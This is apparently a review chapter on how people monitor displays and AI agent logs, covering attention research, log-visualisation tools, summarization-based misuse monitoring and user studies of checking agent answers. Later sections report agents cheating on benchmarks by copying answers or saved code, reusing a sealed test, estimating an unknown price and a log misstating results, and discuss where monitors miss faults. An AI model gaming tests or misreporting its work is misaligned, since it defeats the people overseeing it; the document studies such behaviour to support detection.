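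Hameed, Ferris and colleagues (2009), in *Using Informative Peripheral Visual and Tactile Cues*, tested cues that carried more information. Thirty engineering students checked sums on a screen and, in half the trials, received a cue about a second task. The ordinary cue was an exclamation mark over a small icon, and the others were a flashing green circle above the sum or a vibration on one of three fingers.

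Students detected 83.3 percent of the exclamation marks and 99.2 percent of both the circles and the vibrations. The circles were larger and brighter than the exclamation mark, so their position may not explain the higher detection rate. The students kept their heads still and received a cue every 20 seconds on average, while a real status light may stay unchanged for days.

Students judged slightly fewer sums correctly when a circle flashed (93.8 percent) than when none did (97.4 percent). The vibrations made less difference (95.8 percent compared with 96.9 percent). Hameed and colleagues suggest that a flash can pull the eyes away from the main task, even though the ambient signal was supposed to leave focal vision free for that task.

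### Looking without seeing

People looking for one thing can miss even a large object in plain view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the best-known medical study of this, by Trafton Drew and colleagues (2013), 24 radiologists searched five sets of lung scans for nodules. In the last set, an image of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, faded in and out over five slices. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that 20 of the 24 did not mention it, although they spent an average of 5.8 seconds on those slices and eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it.

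Senders's model counts looks, but this result shows that looking at something doesn't guarantee detecting it. Eye tracking therefore can't prove that a person monitoring a dashboard took in a red tile, even if their gaze crossed it.

A status light should be easier to notice than the gorilla because people know that it exists and what it means, and it can flash. The gorilla was also dark, so radiologists looking for bright nodules had a reason to pass over it. It is unclear whether training helps people notice the unexpected. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* cites a study in which skilled basketball players noticed an unexpected figure in a game more often than novices did, but argues that expertise can also make people more likely to miss such things.

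### Head-up and head-mounted displays

A head-up display projects flight data onto glass in front of pilots so they can read airspeed without looking down. In 1980, Fischer, Haines and Price found that pilots using one were more likely to miss another aircraft on the runway, though they did not test the difference statistically. A person can evidently see two things in the same direction without attending to both.

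*Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled 25 sets of results from realistic cockpit simulations. The table shows the share of unexpected events that pilots missed, split first by how surprising the event was and then by where it happened.

| Type of event | With head-up display | Without |
|---|---|---|
| The first surprise in an experiment | 37% | 48% |
| Later unexpected events | 40% | 28% |
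| Outside the aircraft | 36% | 27% |
| Inside the cockpit | 46% | 51% |

Pilots with a head-up display missed significantly more of the outside events and more of the later ones. They did not miss more of the first surprises, which are the closest match to an aircraft that should not be on the runway. Wickens and colleagues point out that several of the experiments without a head-up display used another compelling screen lower in the cockpit, which drew pilots' eyes away from the window. An earlier meta-analysis found that head-up displays made pilots miss more very rare events but helped with most other tasks. Head-up displays probably do make pilots miss some events, but the size of the effect depends a great deal on what the display replaces.

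A head-mounted display keeps data in view wherever the wearer turns, which could help an anaesthetist who can't see the monitor while working on a patient. David Liu, Penelope Sanderson and colleagues tested this in simulators in 2009. In one experiment, 12 anaesthetists could move freely. The display didn't change how many events they detected or how quickly, but they spent more time looking towards the patient with it. In a second experiment, 12 anaesthetists monitored a patient while doing a demanding manual task. With the display, they detected two of four events faster and one more slowly. Liu's team found no clear sign of the blindness seen in pilots, but 12 people are too few to rule it out.

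The wearer may also have to do extra work to use the display. In *Attentional Tunneling in Pilots During a Visual Tracking Task* (Van der Burg, Ledegang and colleagues, 2024), 18 military pilots tried to hold a simulated aircraft level while turning their heads to keep a moving target inside a circle. They moved the stick the wrong way, making the aircraft roll further, an average of 2.8 times with no target to follow, 3.9 times with a large circle and 4.9 times with a small one. Their flying got worse even with the large circle, which was so easy that they kept the target inside it practically all the time. Adding clutter to the display had no detectable effect.

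### Interrupting by sight, sound or touch

In pooled results from 29 studies of simulated vehicle control, people handled an interruption better when they heard it than when they saw it, but their steering or flying was generally no better. This only partly supports multiple resource theory, which predicts that both tasks should benefit when a person doing a visual task gets a spoken interruption rather than a written one.

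A likely reason is auditory pre-emption. People drop what they are doing to listen, because a sudden sound attracts attention and speech is lost unless they deal with it immediately. They can leave a written message until they reach a good stopping point. With speech, the interruption to the main task cancels the benefit of keeping the eyes free. Wickens lists pre-emption among the findings his model does not explain, because the model predicts how much two tasks interfere but not which one suffers.

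Very simple sounds may avoid the problem. In an experiment, 62 people tracked a moving target, and visual icons disrupted their tracking more than tones did, as the theory predicts. The disruption lasted about 1.5 seconds. A spoken message can hold attention much longer than a tone that needs only one quick response, because the tone leaves little to listen to.

The same reasoning favours text when the main task is listening. In Kara Latorella's flight simulator study, pilots made far fewer errors on listening tasks when an interrupting instruction from air traffic control arrived as text instead of speech.

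Touch attracts attention without using the eyes or ears. In a companion to the peripheral-display experiment, Sklar and Sarter signalled mode changes by vibrating the pilot's wrist. Pilots detected nearly all the changes, even during the most demanding flying, and misidentified 7 of 168. In a simulated battlefield task that Sarter describes, people who could choose how to send messages preferred vibrations for critical events and text for anything that could wait. Two or four buzzes can show how urgent a message is, but not what has happened.

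If one of these signals shows only that something needs attention, the monitor has to stop work to find out whether it was worth stopping. Sarter reports an experiment in which 48 people directed simulated air traffic while other tasks waited. Those who were automatically shown how urgent each waiting task was, and whether it would require looking or listening, directed the traffic better. All the participants put off visual tasks longest, which makes sense when the main job is also visual.

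### Objections to the theory

Harold Pashler and other psychologists argue that people can choose only one response at a time. If a tone and a light come a fraction of a second apart and each needs its own response, people respond late to the second, even if they answer the first by voice and the second by hand. Multiple resource theory seems to predict little interference, since the two tasks use different senses and different kinds of response.

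Wickens replies that this bottleneck account is a version of multiple resource theory in which the resource for choosing responses is extremely scarce and the resources for perceiving are more plentiful. Wickens thus reconciles the two accounts but concedes a good deal to Pashler. On this view, a reviewer may notice a light while judging a log, but can't decide what to do about it until she has finished that judgement or put it aside. A glanceable display can therefore save looking time without saving any decision time.

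Measuring demand is a harder problem. An analyst who already knows that two tasks interfere can give them high demand ratings, and the model will then appear to predict the interference. Adding resources to the model makes this easier, and one rival version of the theory has 17 resources. Wickens limited his model to divisions that match both known differences in the brain and choices a designer can make, such as speech or text. To avoid this problem, analysts can also set their ratings before they collect any data.

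These restrictions help, but they don't provide a unit for measuring demand. Wickens accepts that no single scale shows where a person becomes overloaded, and the model can only compare designs. It could support a claim that a light will interfere less than a text message, but it can't show whether a reviewer could handle ten such lights or whether their miss rate would stay under a stated limit.

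### What a status light can carry

Information theory offers a way to estimate how much a glance can convey. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit when both answers are equally likely, and a signal with N equally likely states carries log₂ N bits. Each cue in Hameed's experiment could show one of three locations, one of three levels of importance and one of two durations. That makes 18 possible messages, or about 4.2 bits.

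Students understood the location correctly 95.1 percent of the time, the importance 88.2 percent and the duration 83.1 percent. They got all three right 70.7 percent of the time, close to the 69.7 percent expected if the errors were independent. If the wrong answers were also spread evenly, the students received about 2.5 of the 4.2 bits, roughly what a six-state cue would convey if nobody misread it.

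Status lights usually convey much less per glance, because their states are far from equally likely. If a light is red 1 percent of the time and green otherwise, the average glance yields 0.08 bits. Someone who keeps checking it will learn almost nothing from most glances, so it is better to have the light flash when it changes and let her ignore it the rest of the time.

A tile for an AI agent could use colour to show whether the agent is working, waiting for approval or stopped by an error. The three colours can carry at most 1.6 bits. In a grid of 20 tiles, the position of the tile that changes identifies the agent, which adds at most 4.3 bits if the monitor can tell neighbouring tiles apart without looking straight at them. Hameed's students had to distinguish only three positions. The tile could also become taller as the agent's spending rises, since people can often take in two features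 of a single object together.

None of this shows the monitor where in the run to look. Picking out one step among 500 takes another 9 bits, and explaining why it was wrong takes far more. The tile could print the step number, but software would first have to find the faulty step, and the monitor would have to read the number with focal vision. A green tile also looks the same whether the agent is doing well or the tile stopped updating an hour ago. Adding grey for "no recent data" raises the tile's maximum from 1.6 bits to 2, and four states are still few enough to learn.

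## How can a very large event log be shown so that a person can explore it?

A status tile can show that one agent out of twenty has run into trouble, but the person monitoring still has to find where in the run it happened. A search box helps if she knows which word to look for. Often she has only a vague suspicion, or none at all, and needs a display that lets her scan the whole log, notice something odd and open the entries behind it.

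### Overview first

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, wrote the best-known rule for such displays: "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". *The Eyes Have It* (Shneiderman, 1996) prints the rule ten times in a row, once for each project in which he had rediscovered it.

In a log viewer, the overview might be a tall strip with one thin coloured line per entry. The user zooms in on a busy stretch, filters out the kinds of entry she doesn't care about, and clicks on a remaining entry to read it in full. Shneiderman added that a user also needs to see how items relate to each other, go back over her steps, and save a subset for later.

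He also said that an overview next to a detail view works when the detail view magnifies the data by a factor of 3 to 30. Suppose a log has 100,000 lines and the window fits 50. Going straight from the overview to the text would take a factor of 2,000, and even two stages would need a factor of about 45 each. Three stages of about 13 each would work, so the designer needs two intermediate views.

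Shneiderman called the rule only a starting point, and it came from experience building systems, not from experiments. Hornbæk and Hertzum (2011) noted that "overview" in the rule can mean either a person's grasp of the whole or a component on the screen. Shneiderman begins by discussing how people gain that grasp, but his examples are all screen components. A person can look at a miniature map of a log and still not understand the log.

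Some logs are too large to draw in full. An ordinary screen has about two million pixels, so a log with ten million entries can't have one pixel per entry. In 2006 Daniel Keim and colleagues revised the rule for such data. In their version, software analyses the data first and shows what it identifies as important. The user then zooms, filters and runs further analyses before opening the details. This makes a huge log manageable, but it has the same weakness as highlighting. If the analysis doesn't flag an entry, the user has no reason to zoom in on that part of the log.

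### From raw rows to a tree

Many logs consist of separate records, such as patients, customer orders or agent runs, that go through similar events. Designers can compress these a great deal by drawing shared sequences only once. Here is a small log of five runs, A to E, by a coding agent:

```
09:00  A  edit        09:08  B  test
09:01  B  edit        09:09  A  submit
09:02  D  edit        09:11  C  edit
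09:03  E  search      09:12  E  test
09:04  A  test        09:14  B  submit
09:05  C  edit        09:15  C  test
09:06  D  submit      09:17  C  submit
09:07  E  edit        09:18  E  submit
```

One run breaks a rule the team cares about, but it is hard to spot because events from different runs are mixed together. The software first groups the events by run and puts each group in order.

| Run | Sequence |
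|---|---|
| A | edit, test, submit |
| B | edit, test, submit |
| C | edit, edit, test, submit |
| D | edit, submit |
| E | search, edit, test, submit |

It then merges runs that begin with the same events, up to the point where they differ. Each entry in the tree below is one bar on the screen, and the number is how many runs pass through it.

```
edit (4)
 ├─ test (2) ── submit (2)
 ├─ edit (1) ── test (1) ── submit (1)
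 └─ submit (1)
search (1) ── edit (1) ── test (1) ── submit (1)
```

The 16 rows have become 11 bars. The third branch shows that one run submitted its work without testing it.

The tree improves if the user aligns the runs on an event they all share. If she chooses "submit", the software lines up the five submissions and merges backwards from there:

```
submit (5)
 ├─ after test (4) ── after edit (4)
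 │                     ├─ after edit (1)
 │                     └─ after search (1)
 └─ after edit (1)
```

This takes six bars instead of 11 and leaves out no events. The untested run now stands out at the first fork. Run E merges with the others because its early search no longer separates it from them.

The user can also simplify the events themselves. If she replaces repeated edits with a single edit and filters out searches, the forward tree shrinks to four bars:

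```
edit (5)
 ├─ test (4) ── submit (4)
 └─ submit (1)
```

The missing test is now very easy to see, but runs C and E look exactly like A and B. If the agent in run E had searched for the answer to an exercise it was supposed to solve itself, the simplified tree would not show that search. Alignment only rearranges the log, so it is safer to try alignment before replacing or removing anything.

Linked views let the user see the individual runs that the tree has merged. Clicking the bar for the untested submission selects run D in a list beside the tree, and she can then open its rows. The tree also averages the time between events, so the four minutes between edit and test in run A and the seven in run B appear as one gap of five and a half minutes, but the list still has both times.

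### Simplifying a real log

Shneiderman's group built LifeFlow in 2011 to draw merged trees of this kind. Researchers at the US Army's Pharmacovigilance Center, which studies the safety of medicines, wanted to use it for prescriptions, which last for weeks instead of happening at a single moment. The group rebuilt the program to handle events that have a duration and renamed it EventFlow.

In *Temporal Event Sequence Simplification*, Monroe, Lan and colleagues describe Army researchers who wanted to know whether doctors were prescribing LABAs, a strong type of asthma medicine, only after milder treatments had failed. When the researchers loaded their data, the records of just 100 patients produced a tree with 2,724 bars, which someone compared to confetti.

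Long records merge badly because they have many chances to diverge. If two records that match so far have an 80 percent chance of sharing the next event, about 11 percent of pairs will still match after 10 events, and about one pair in 70,000 after 50. If using fewer, broader event types raises that chance to 95 percent, about 60 percent of pairs will still match after 10 events and about 8 percent after 50.

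The researchers simplified the log in steps, using a tool that replaces one pattern of events with another, like find-and-replace in a word processor.

| Step | Bars left |
|---|---|
| Raw records | 2,724 |
| Remove irrelevant kinds of event | 2,694 |
| Replace a LABA and a steroid taken together with one combined treatment | 2,061 |
| Replace the prescription that began LABA treatment with a "new LABA" event | 1,993 |
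| Join prescriptions within 14 days of each other into one course | 1,450 |
| Treat similar low-dose medicines as one | 1,332 |
| Align all patients on the new LABA | 1,123 |
| Hide everything more than six months before or after it | 491 |

They then saw at once that many patients had received no other treatment in the six months before the LABA, contrary to recommended practice.

The average bar height also grew from 1.14 to 2.08 percent of the screen's height. A bar's height is the share of patients who pass through it, so the number of bars times their average height gives the number of marks per patient, which fell from about 31 to about 10. Most of the simplification therefore came from removing or combining events, and a smaller part came from patients' records merging better.

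Each removal depends on a medical judgement. Joining prescriptions within 14 days of each other makes sense if patients refill them a little early or late, but it would also hide a few days of double dosing. With the six-month window, a patient who tried a milder treatment eight months earlier looks the same as one who never tried any.

Aligning the records also exposed a mistake in the data. An attribute marked one LABA prescription in each record as the patient's first, but when the researchers lined up the records on it, they saw that many patients had earlier ones. The rule used to mark first prescriptions checked only the previous three months, while the records covered a year. To decide whether a six-month rule would be better, the researchers narrowed the display to the 26 affected patients, then to LABA prescriptions, then to six months. With 35 bars left, they could see that the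 new rule would exclude only one patient, so they kept the existing data.

In another study, the same researchers asked whether doctors' records wrongly listed some long-term opioid users as short-term ones. They first combined the prescriptions into short, intermediate and long episodes of use, which cut the display from 1,064 bars to 180. With one click, they then removed everyone with a single short episode, more than 60 percent of the patients. People monitoring AI agents could use this approach too. On a screen 1,000 pixels high, one odd run among 1,000 is a line one pixel thick, but removing the common, harmless paths lets the rare ones expand to fill the space.

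In *Coping with Volume and Variety in Temporal Event Sequences* (2017), Fan Du, Catherine Plaisant and colleagues collected 15 such strategies from 20 case studies. Some extract only the records or events that bear on a question, and others simplify patterns, as the Army researchers did. Analysts often apply such strategies in several rounds. Temporal folding splits a long record into shorter ones, for example one per week or day, so that repeated patterns can merge.

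Monroe and colleagues had done something similar with a basketball game, cutting it into pairs of possessions, one by each team, and treating each pair as a record. They also worked in the opposite direction from the asthma study, merging events until the picture was too simple and then restoring the detail each question required. An analyst could cut up a long agent run the same way, starting a new record after every test, to see which attempts went differently from the rest.

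Software could do more of this work by grouping similar records automatically, as Keim's rule suggests. Monroe and colleagues object that similarity depends on the question. Two patients may have taken a medicine for the same length of time but differ greatly in how often they visited an emergency room. Medical researchers can also rarely judge whether a grouping algorithm has worked well. But manual simplification depends on having a question too. Monroe and colleagues warn that people looking for new ideas, instead of testing one they already have, may remove what they would have found. A monitor looking for a fault that nobody has thought of runs the same risk.

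The evidence for EventFlow comes from case studies in which experts learned something useful. These studies show that people can explore these logs, but they don't report a hit rate or compare the tree with another display.

### Overview, zooming and fisheye displays compared

Researchers have run many experiments on the more general problem of showing detail and context together. *A Review of Overview+Detail, Zooming, and Focus+Context Interfaces* (Cockburn, Karlson and Bederson, 2008) compares three main designs. An overview-plus-detail display shows the whole and a part in separate windows, as online maps do with a small inset map. A zooming display shows both in one window, at different times. A focus-plus-context display fits both into a single picture, usually by enlarging the part of interest and shrinking the rest. People often call this a fisheye view.

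Each design has a drawback. With two windows, people have to work out how one relates to the other. After zooming in, they have to remember what was around them. A fisheye view distorts distances, and items may move as the user reaches for them. How well each design works depends heavily on the task.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Finding facts in medical histories drawn as timelines | Overview plus detail was faster than zooming |
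| Finding one odd shape among nine | Overview plus detail with zooming was fastest, and panning and zooming alone was slowest |
| Navigating a map | Adding an overview slowed people down if the labels already adapted to the zoom level, and otherwise made no difference |
| Monitoring a network on a mobile device | Zooming worked best |
| Finding the way around program code | A fisheye view was faster than a plain listing |
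| Steering in a driving simulator | Two separate screens did worse than one screen with a sharp centre and a coarser surround |

The driving result matters for live monitoring, where a driver or plant operator may miss an event while switching between windows.

In the experiment most relevant to log reviewers, Kasper Hornbæk and Erik Frøkjær had people read scientific papers as plain text, with thumbnails of the pages alongside, or in a fisheye view. The fisheye view kept headings and the first and last paragraphs of each section at normal size and shrank the other paragraphs until the reader clicked on them. People read fastest with the fisheye view but understood the least, while those using the thumbnails took longest and understood the most.

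People's preferences were also a poor guide to their performance. In the map experiment, they preferred the overview even though it never made them faster and they remembered the map better without it. In another study, an overview of a large tree saved no time, but people enjoyed the work more and found it less physically demanding.

An experiment by Matthew Plumlee and Colin Ware helps explain why no design is always best. People did better with zooming when they had little to remember and with several windows when they had a lot. Someone checking a single log entry can zoom in and out again, but someone comparing an agent's plan with what it did 400 steps later would do better with both on the screen.

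Cockburn and colleagues conclude that the research offers no clear rule for choosing between the designs, though supporting both detail and context usually works better than a single fixed view. They recommend that the overview update immediately when users move through the detail view, but that the detail view stay where it is when users browse the overview, so that they can look around without losing their place.

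Few of these experiments asked people to find faults in a dense display. Upton, Doherty and O'Regan did this in *Usability Evaluation of an Ecological Interface for Process Control Health Monitoring*, using charts of 300 sensors from a semiconductor factory, covering 20 measurements on each of 15 machines. The existing chart plotted every reading as an icon against a numerical scale, so icons with similar values covered each other. The new chart gave each sensor a fixed cell in a grid and made off-target readings larger and more vivid.

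Twenty people, none of them process engineers, looked for off-target sensors, faulty machines and other specified problems. They were generally faster and made fewer errors with the grid, although the advantage was often too small to be sure of when a chart contained three problems. The grid helped most clearly with finding off-target machines, because it lined up all the readings from each machine. However, it doesn't show exact values, only which of a few ranges each reading falls in. The participants knew what kind of problem to look for, so the results don't show whether either chart would help someone notice an unfamiliar kind.

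### Looking things up in agent logs

Designers have begun to apply these ideas to the trajectories of AI agents. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that shows several agents as workers in a cartoon office. Clicking on a desk opens that agent's trajectory. One view lists the agent's reasoning, tool calls and results as separate, visually distinct cards. Another is a timeline of how long each activity took, and others show the files the agent wrote and the commands it ran.

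Eight people examined one agent run in AgentGUI and another in the Hermes Dashboard, an existing viewer for the same kind of agent. The runs had lasted 19 to 40 minutes. For each run, participants answered 14 or 15 questions about what the agent had done, how it had spent its time, what it had produced and what had gone wrong. Both programs contained the same information, and half the participants used AgentGUI first.

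| | AgentGUI | Hermes Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 90 seconds | 145 seconds |
| Correct answers | 93% | 80% |
| Correct answers per hour | about 37 | about 20 |

The last row combines the other two. The difference in time is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.023). The difference in accuracy is less certain, because it is partly due to one score of 50 percent with the dashboard. If that was a single participant's score, the other seven averaged about 84 percent.

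Compared with the dashboard, AgentGUI saved participants the most time on questions about the agent's output files (74 seconds) and about how the agent had spent its time (59 seconds). The second saving shows the benefit of doing a common calculation for the reader, since AgentGUI charted the time spent, while dashboard users had to work it out from message timestamps.

But the study measured lookup rather than detection. Participants knew from the questions what to find, and in the quiz they also knew where in each program to look. A reviewer at work has to think of the question herself, and a display that makes it easy to find how many times the agent ran the final test will not help if nobody thinks to ask.

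The runs would have made good material for a detection test. In one, the agent was supposed to write better instructions for answering medical questions, and it broke the rules by copying the answers to the practice questions into them. It then scored 100 percent on the practice questions and 42 percent on new ones. In another, the agent used a sealed test twice. Zhao and colleagues could have given people these runs with no list of questions and asked whether they would accept the work.

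### Finding the options an agent rejected

Suh and colleagues built Atlas after interviewing researchers about their agents' runs. It is designed for people who don't yet know what to ask. Its main view is also a tree, but it shows a single run instead of merging many. The research goal is at the root, and each node is one turn by the agent. Branches show the directions the agent pursued, put off or ruled out, with its reasons for ruling them out. Clicking a node opens a card that describes what the agent did and links to the papers, hypotheses and experiments that came out of that turn.

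The user can also arrange those outputs as a list, a timeline, a table, a graph of connections, clusters by topic, or points on two scales, such as how new and how feasible each hypothesis is. A selection carries over when the user switches views. In an example from the paper, a user sees that one topic cluster contains few papers, switches to the tree, and finds that the agent had ruled that topic out because the question was too vague.

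Fourteen researchers each reviewed two agent runs on topics from their own work, one in Atlas and one in a standard workspace with a chat panel and a file viewer. The agents had worked for 84 minutes on average and produced 170 outputs per run, mostly papers they had found. Participants had 20 minutes for each review. They rated how well they could understand the agent's decisions at a median of 6.0 out of 7 with Atlas and 3.8 with the standard workspace. Median workload was 8.8 out of 20 with Atlas and 12.0 with the standard workspace. Three people found it easier to stay oriented in the standard workspace, mostly because they were still learning Atlas.

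The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure accuracy, so the ratings don't show that anyone caught more errors. The study also can't show whether reviews became faster, because the time limit was fixed. Effective monitoring throughput could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

The study's most useful finding is that participants using the chat panel often failed to notice options that the agent had turned down, even though the text included all of them. The average run contained about 22 options that the agent had put off and six that it had ruled out. One participant called such a path "much more difficult to identify" in the chat, where a reader has to recognize each option in a long narrative and remember it while reading on. The tree shows the same options side by side, and eight participants used them as a list of ideas for what to try next.

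A display that includes everything can therefore still omit information in practice, because a reviewer who skims a transcript may not see a decision on page 30.

The tree also has omissions, because it depends on what the agent writes down. In one phase of each cycle, Atlas instructs the agent to list two or three options it has put off, unless only one path was plausible. Some of the 22 may be there mainly because the agent had to name something. More seriously, if the agent makes a choice without recording it as a choice, the tree has no branch for it. The wrong sampling limit that one researcher found by accident could easily be missing from such a tree.

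Suh and colleagues describe two similar tools from 2026. AgentTrails turns logs into graphs of the dependencies among tool calls and files, and lets users compare several runs. Graph of Trace draws a research agent's steps and their connections while the agent works. Experts judged its graphs easier to interpret and use than raw logs, but this result also reflects opinion and doesn't measure faults found.

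The best sign that a view like this can expose a fault comes from a less formal trial, in which six of the participants used Atlas for about a week on their own research. One of them had understood from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the trajectory showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the dataset it was supposed to use. This single case doesn't show how often such errors occur or how many the six people missed, but it does show why a reviewer needs a quick way to get from a summary to the steps behind it. Providing one was not enough to make people use it, since most of the six stayed in the chat panel and did not discover the other ways of viewing the outputs on their own.

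## How much reviewing work do AI-written summaries of logs save?

Even a small task can produce a long log. Passi and Singh cite a run in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart. The messages totaled 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. A language model could summarize them in 100 words, which would take 25 seconds. How much this helps a reviewer depends on how many mistakes she still finds, and few studies have measured both reading time and mistakes found.

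### Summaries of summaries

In October 2024 Anthropic let its AI model Claude operate a computer by clicking and typing, and it needed a way to spot misuse. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described the company's system in February 2025. A request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which makes money by faking clicks on advertisements. A filter that scores each request separately can't tell the two apart, so the system looks at many requests together. It works in four steps:

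1. A language model summarizes each interaction, meaning one request to Claude and the response. An interaction can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (pieces of text, each about three-quarters of a word) and include screenshots. The summary takes a few hundred tokens and covers what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the language used.
2. The model reads hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a usage report. The report breaks down the kinds of use, discusses possible harms and cites representative interactions.
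3. The model assigns a harm class, following written definitions and examples. The class decides which reports people read.
4. A reviewer reads the report. If she agrees that it points to misuse, she opens the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

If a user has 200 interactions of 50,000 tokens each, reading them all would take about 520 hours. Reading a 300-token summary of each would take about three hours, and reading a 500-word usage report would take two minutes. But checking the report by reading ten of the originals in full would add 26 hours. Checking is therefore nearly all of the remaining work, and the saving depends mostly on how many originals the reviewer opens and how closely she reads them.

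The system can also catch some harms that aren't in its written definitions, because the model is instructed to look beyond those definitions. For example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

Anthropic's staff checked a sample of the summaries against the original interactions. They judged 96 percent accurate enough and 98 percent complete enough to decide whether the use was harmful, allowing for minor flaws. If the same completeness rate held in the example, about four of the 200 summaries would have a serious gap.

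These ratings of the summaries don't show how much misuse a reviewer detects when she relies on them. The staff also compared the harm classes with reviewers' verdicts, but the published account gives no hit rate or false-alarm rate. Reviewers took their random samples from users whose reports already looked suspicious, so the samples can't reveal a user whom the summaries wrongly cleared.

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) later tested the same method outside Anthropic. Automated monitors recognized more malicious runs when they used hierarchical summaries than when they read the agent's actions and reasoning directly, and the improvement was larger for the newer of two models. This suggests that a good summary can make misuse easier to recognize as well as quicker to read about. The experiment had no human reviewers, so it did not measure how much summaries would help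 people.

### Grouping similar activity

Anthropic has another system, Clio, for finding out what people in general use Claude for. As *Clio* (2024) explains, a language model briefly describes each conversation, for instance by its topic. Software converts the descriptions into lists of numbers, with similar meanings close together, and groups nearby ones into clusters. Another model summarizes each cluster. An analyst can then explore the clusters on a map, moving from a broad category such as writing assistance to a narrower one such as help with a dark comedy.

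Hierarchical summarization covers one user's activity in detail and links to the originals, while Clio summarizes conversations across many users and protects their privacy. Clio removes personal details and, according to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information might still leak out, drops clusters that contain few conversations (fewer than 50, for example) or few users. If one person planned a fraud over thirty conversations, Clio could therefore leave them out, but a usage report on that person should cover them extensively.

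*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) adapts clustering to find misbehaviour by agents. The software summarizes each action in general terms, so that searches for a function in different programs look alike. It then compares groups of actions, such as one model's with those of other models, and shows the reviewer which actions are unusually common in one group. In a coding test called Commit0, the researchers found agents reading a project's saved history and copying the code they were supposed to write. After the test's maintainers removed the history, one model's score fell from 50.0 to 18.8 percent.

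Zhong and colleagues also counted how many actions a reviewer would have to read, on average, to reach the first clear case of cheating in each of three tests.

| Order of reading | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |
| Hodoscope without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Hodoscope with summaries | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The summaries made the most difference on SWE-bench, where without them Hodoscope did no better than random order. Raw actions tend to cluster by the project the agent was working on, which hides what the agents were doing.

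Fixed rules identified the cheating in this comparison, so the counts assume that a person would recognize it on sight. A person might not, since an AI judge shown one such action called it routine. The counts also stop at the first case, so they don't show how many cases a reviewer would miss. A comparison between groups also can't reveal a fault that all the groups share equally.

### People checking an agent's answers

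*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, reports three studies with human participants. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and shows its plan, a description of each action, short summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company had the agent do three tasks at once: put a pizza in an online shopping cart, list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, people and agent together got one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations wrong. The recipe count is lenient, because only one of the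 ten lists was fully correct.

The mistakes were small but changed the result. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the agent added only two items to the cart, but the participant believed a log entry that listed three.

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand. The first was a flowchart of the agent's main steps, and the second was a short text with links to screenshots. The third was a list of the answer's requirements, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the agent's assumptions. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether finished answers were right.

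| | Flowchart | Text with links | List of requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Right answers judged correctly | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per answer | 391 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds |
| Correct judgements per hour | 5.3 | 5.8 | 5.3 |

The last row combines accuracy and time over all the answers. People missed far fewer errors with the list than with the flowchart, but they took a third longer, so they made no more correct judgements per hour. A team that needs to avoid misses should still prefer the list. The times include thinking aloud and typing a response. Each kind of summary also had its own three questions, so some of the difference may be due to harder questions.

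### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." Whether the process looks reasonable is a fair test of the agent's plan, but it doesn't show whether the agent carried the plan out properly. On a flowchart, a box marked "find child's ticket price" looks the same whether the agent read the price on the aquarium's website or made it up.

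A reasonable-looking process can be weak evidence that an agent's answer is right. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of an agent's answers are wrong, and that the process looks reasonable for 95 percent of the right answers and 80 percent of the wrong ones. A reasonable-looking process then raises the chance that the answer is right only from 50 to 54 percent, while an odd-looking one raises the chance that it is wrong from 50 to 80 percent. Reviewers should therefore look for strange steps, but should not be much reassured if they find none.

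Supporting evidence can mislead in a similar way. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display showed evidence "for all the criteria that I can think of". The agent chose which pages to visit, so a reviewer who follows its links sees only the sources it used. People also tended to check what was easy to check. In the third study, nine of the 12 participants checked parts such as the arithmetic, and people often missed errors elsewhere.

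Reviewers still need to look at the process. Passi and Singh describe an agent that compared how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then for the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the result passed the laboratory's check. It would also have met a list of requirements that covered only the result.

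### The controlled study

The third study tested an improved version of the list on 12 new people. The ordinary display contained the agent's log and screenshots. The new display added the requirements, the assumptions, and highlights that linked each item to the relevant part of the log. Each person judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. They had about five minutes per answer and could use the web.

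| | Ordinary display | With linked requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Confidence in wrongly accepted answers (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the second and third rows follow from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report. They show that people caught no more errors with the new display than with the ordinary one. The whole difference in accuracy comes from two correct answers that people rejected with the ordinary display.

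With so few people, the true effects could be quite different. The effect on accuracy was 0.18 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.94, or very roughly from 12 percentage points worse to 22 better. The effect on time was −0.29 standard deviations, with an interval from −1.95 to 1.26, or roughly from 78 seconds faster to 50 seconds slower. When people found errors, they seemed to find them sooner, in 230 seconds instead of 271, but the interval for that difference also includes zero.

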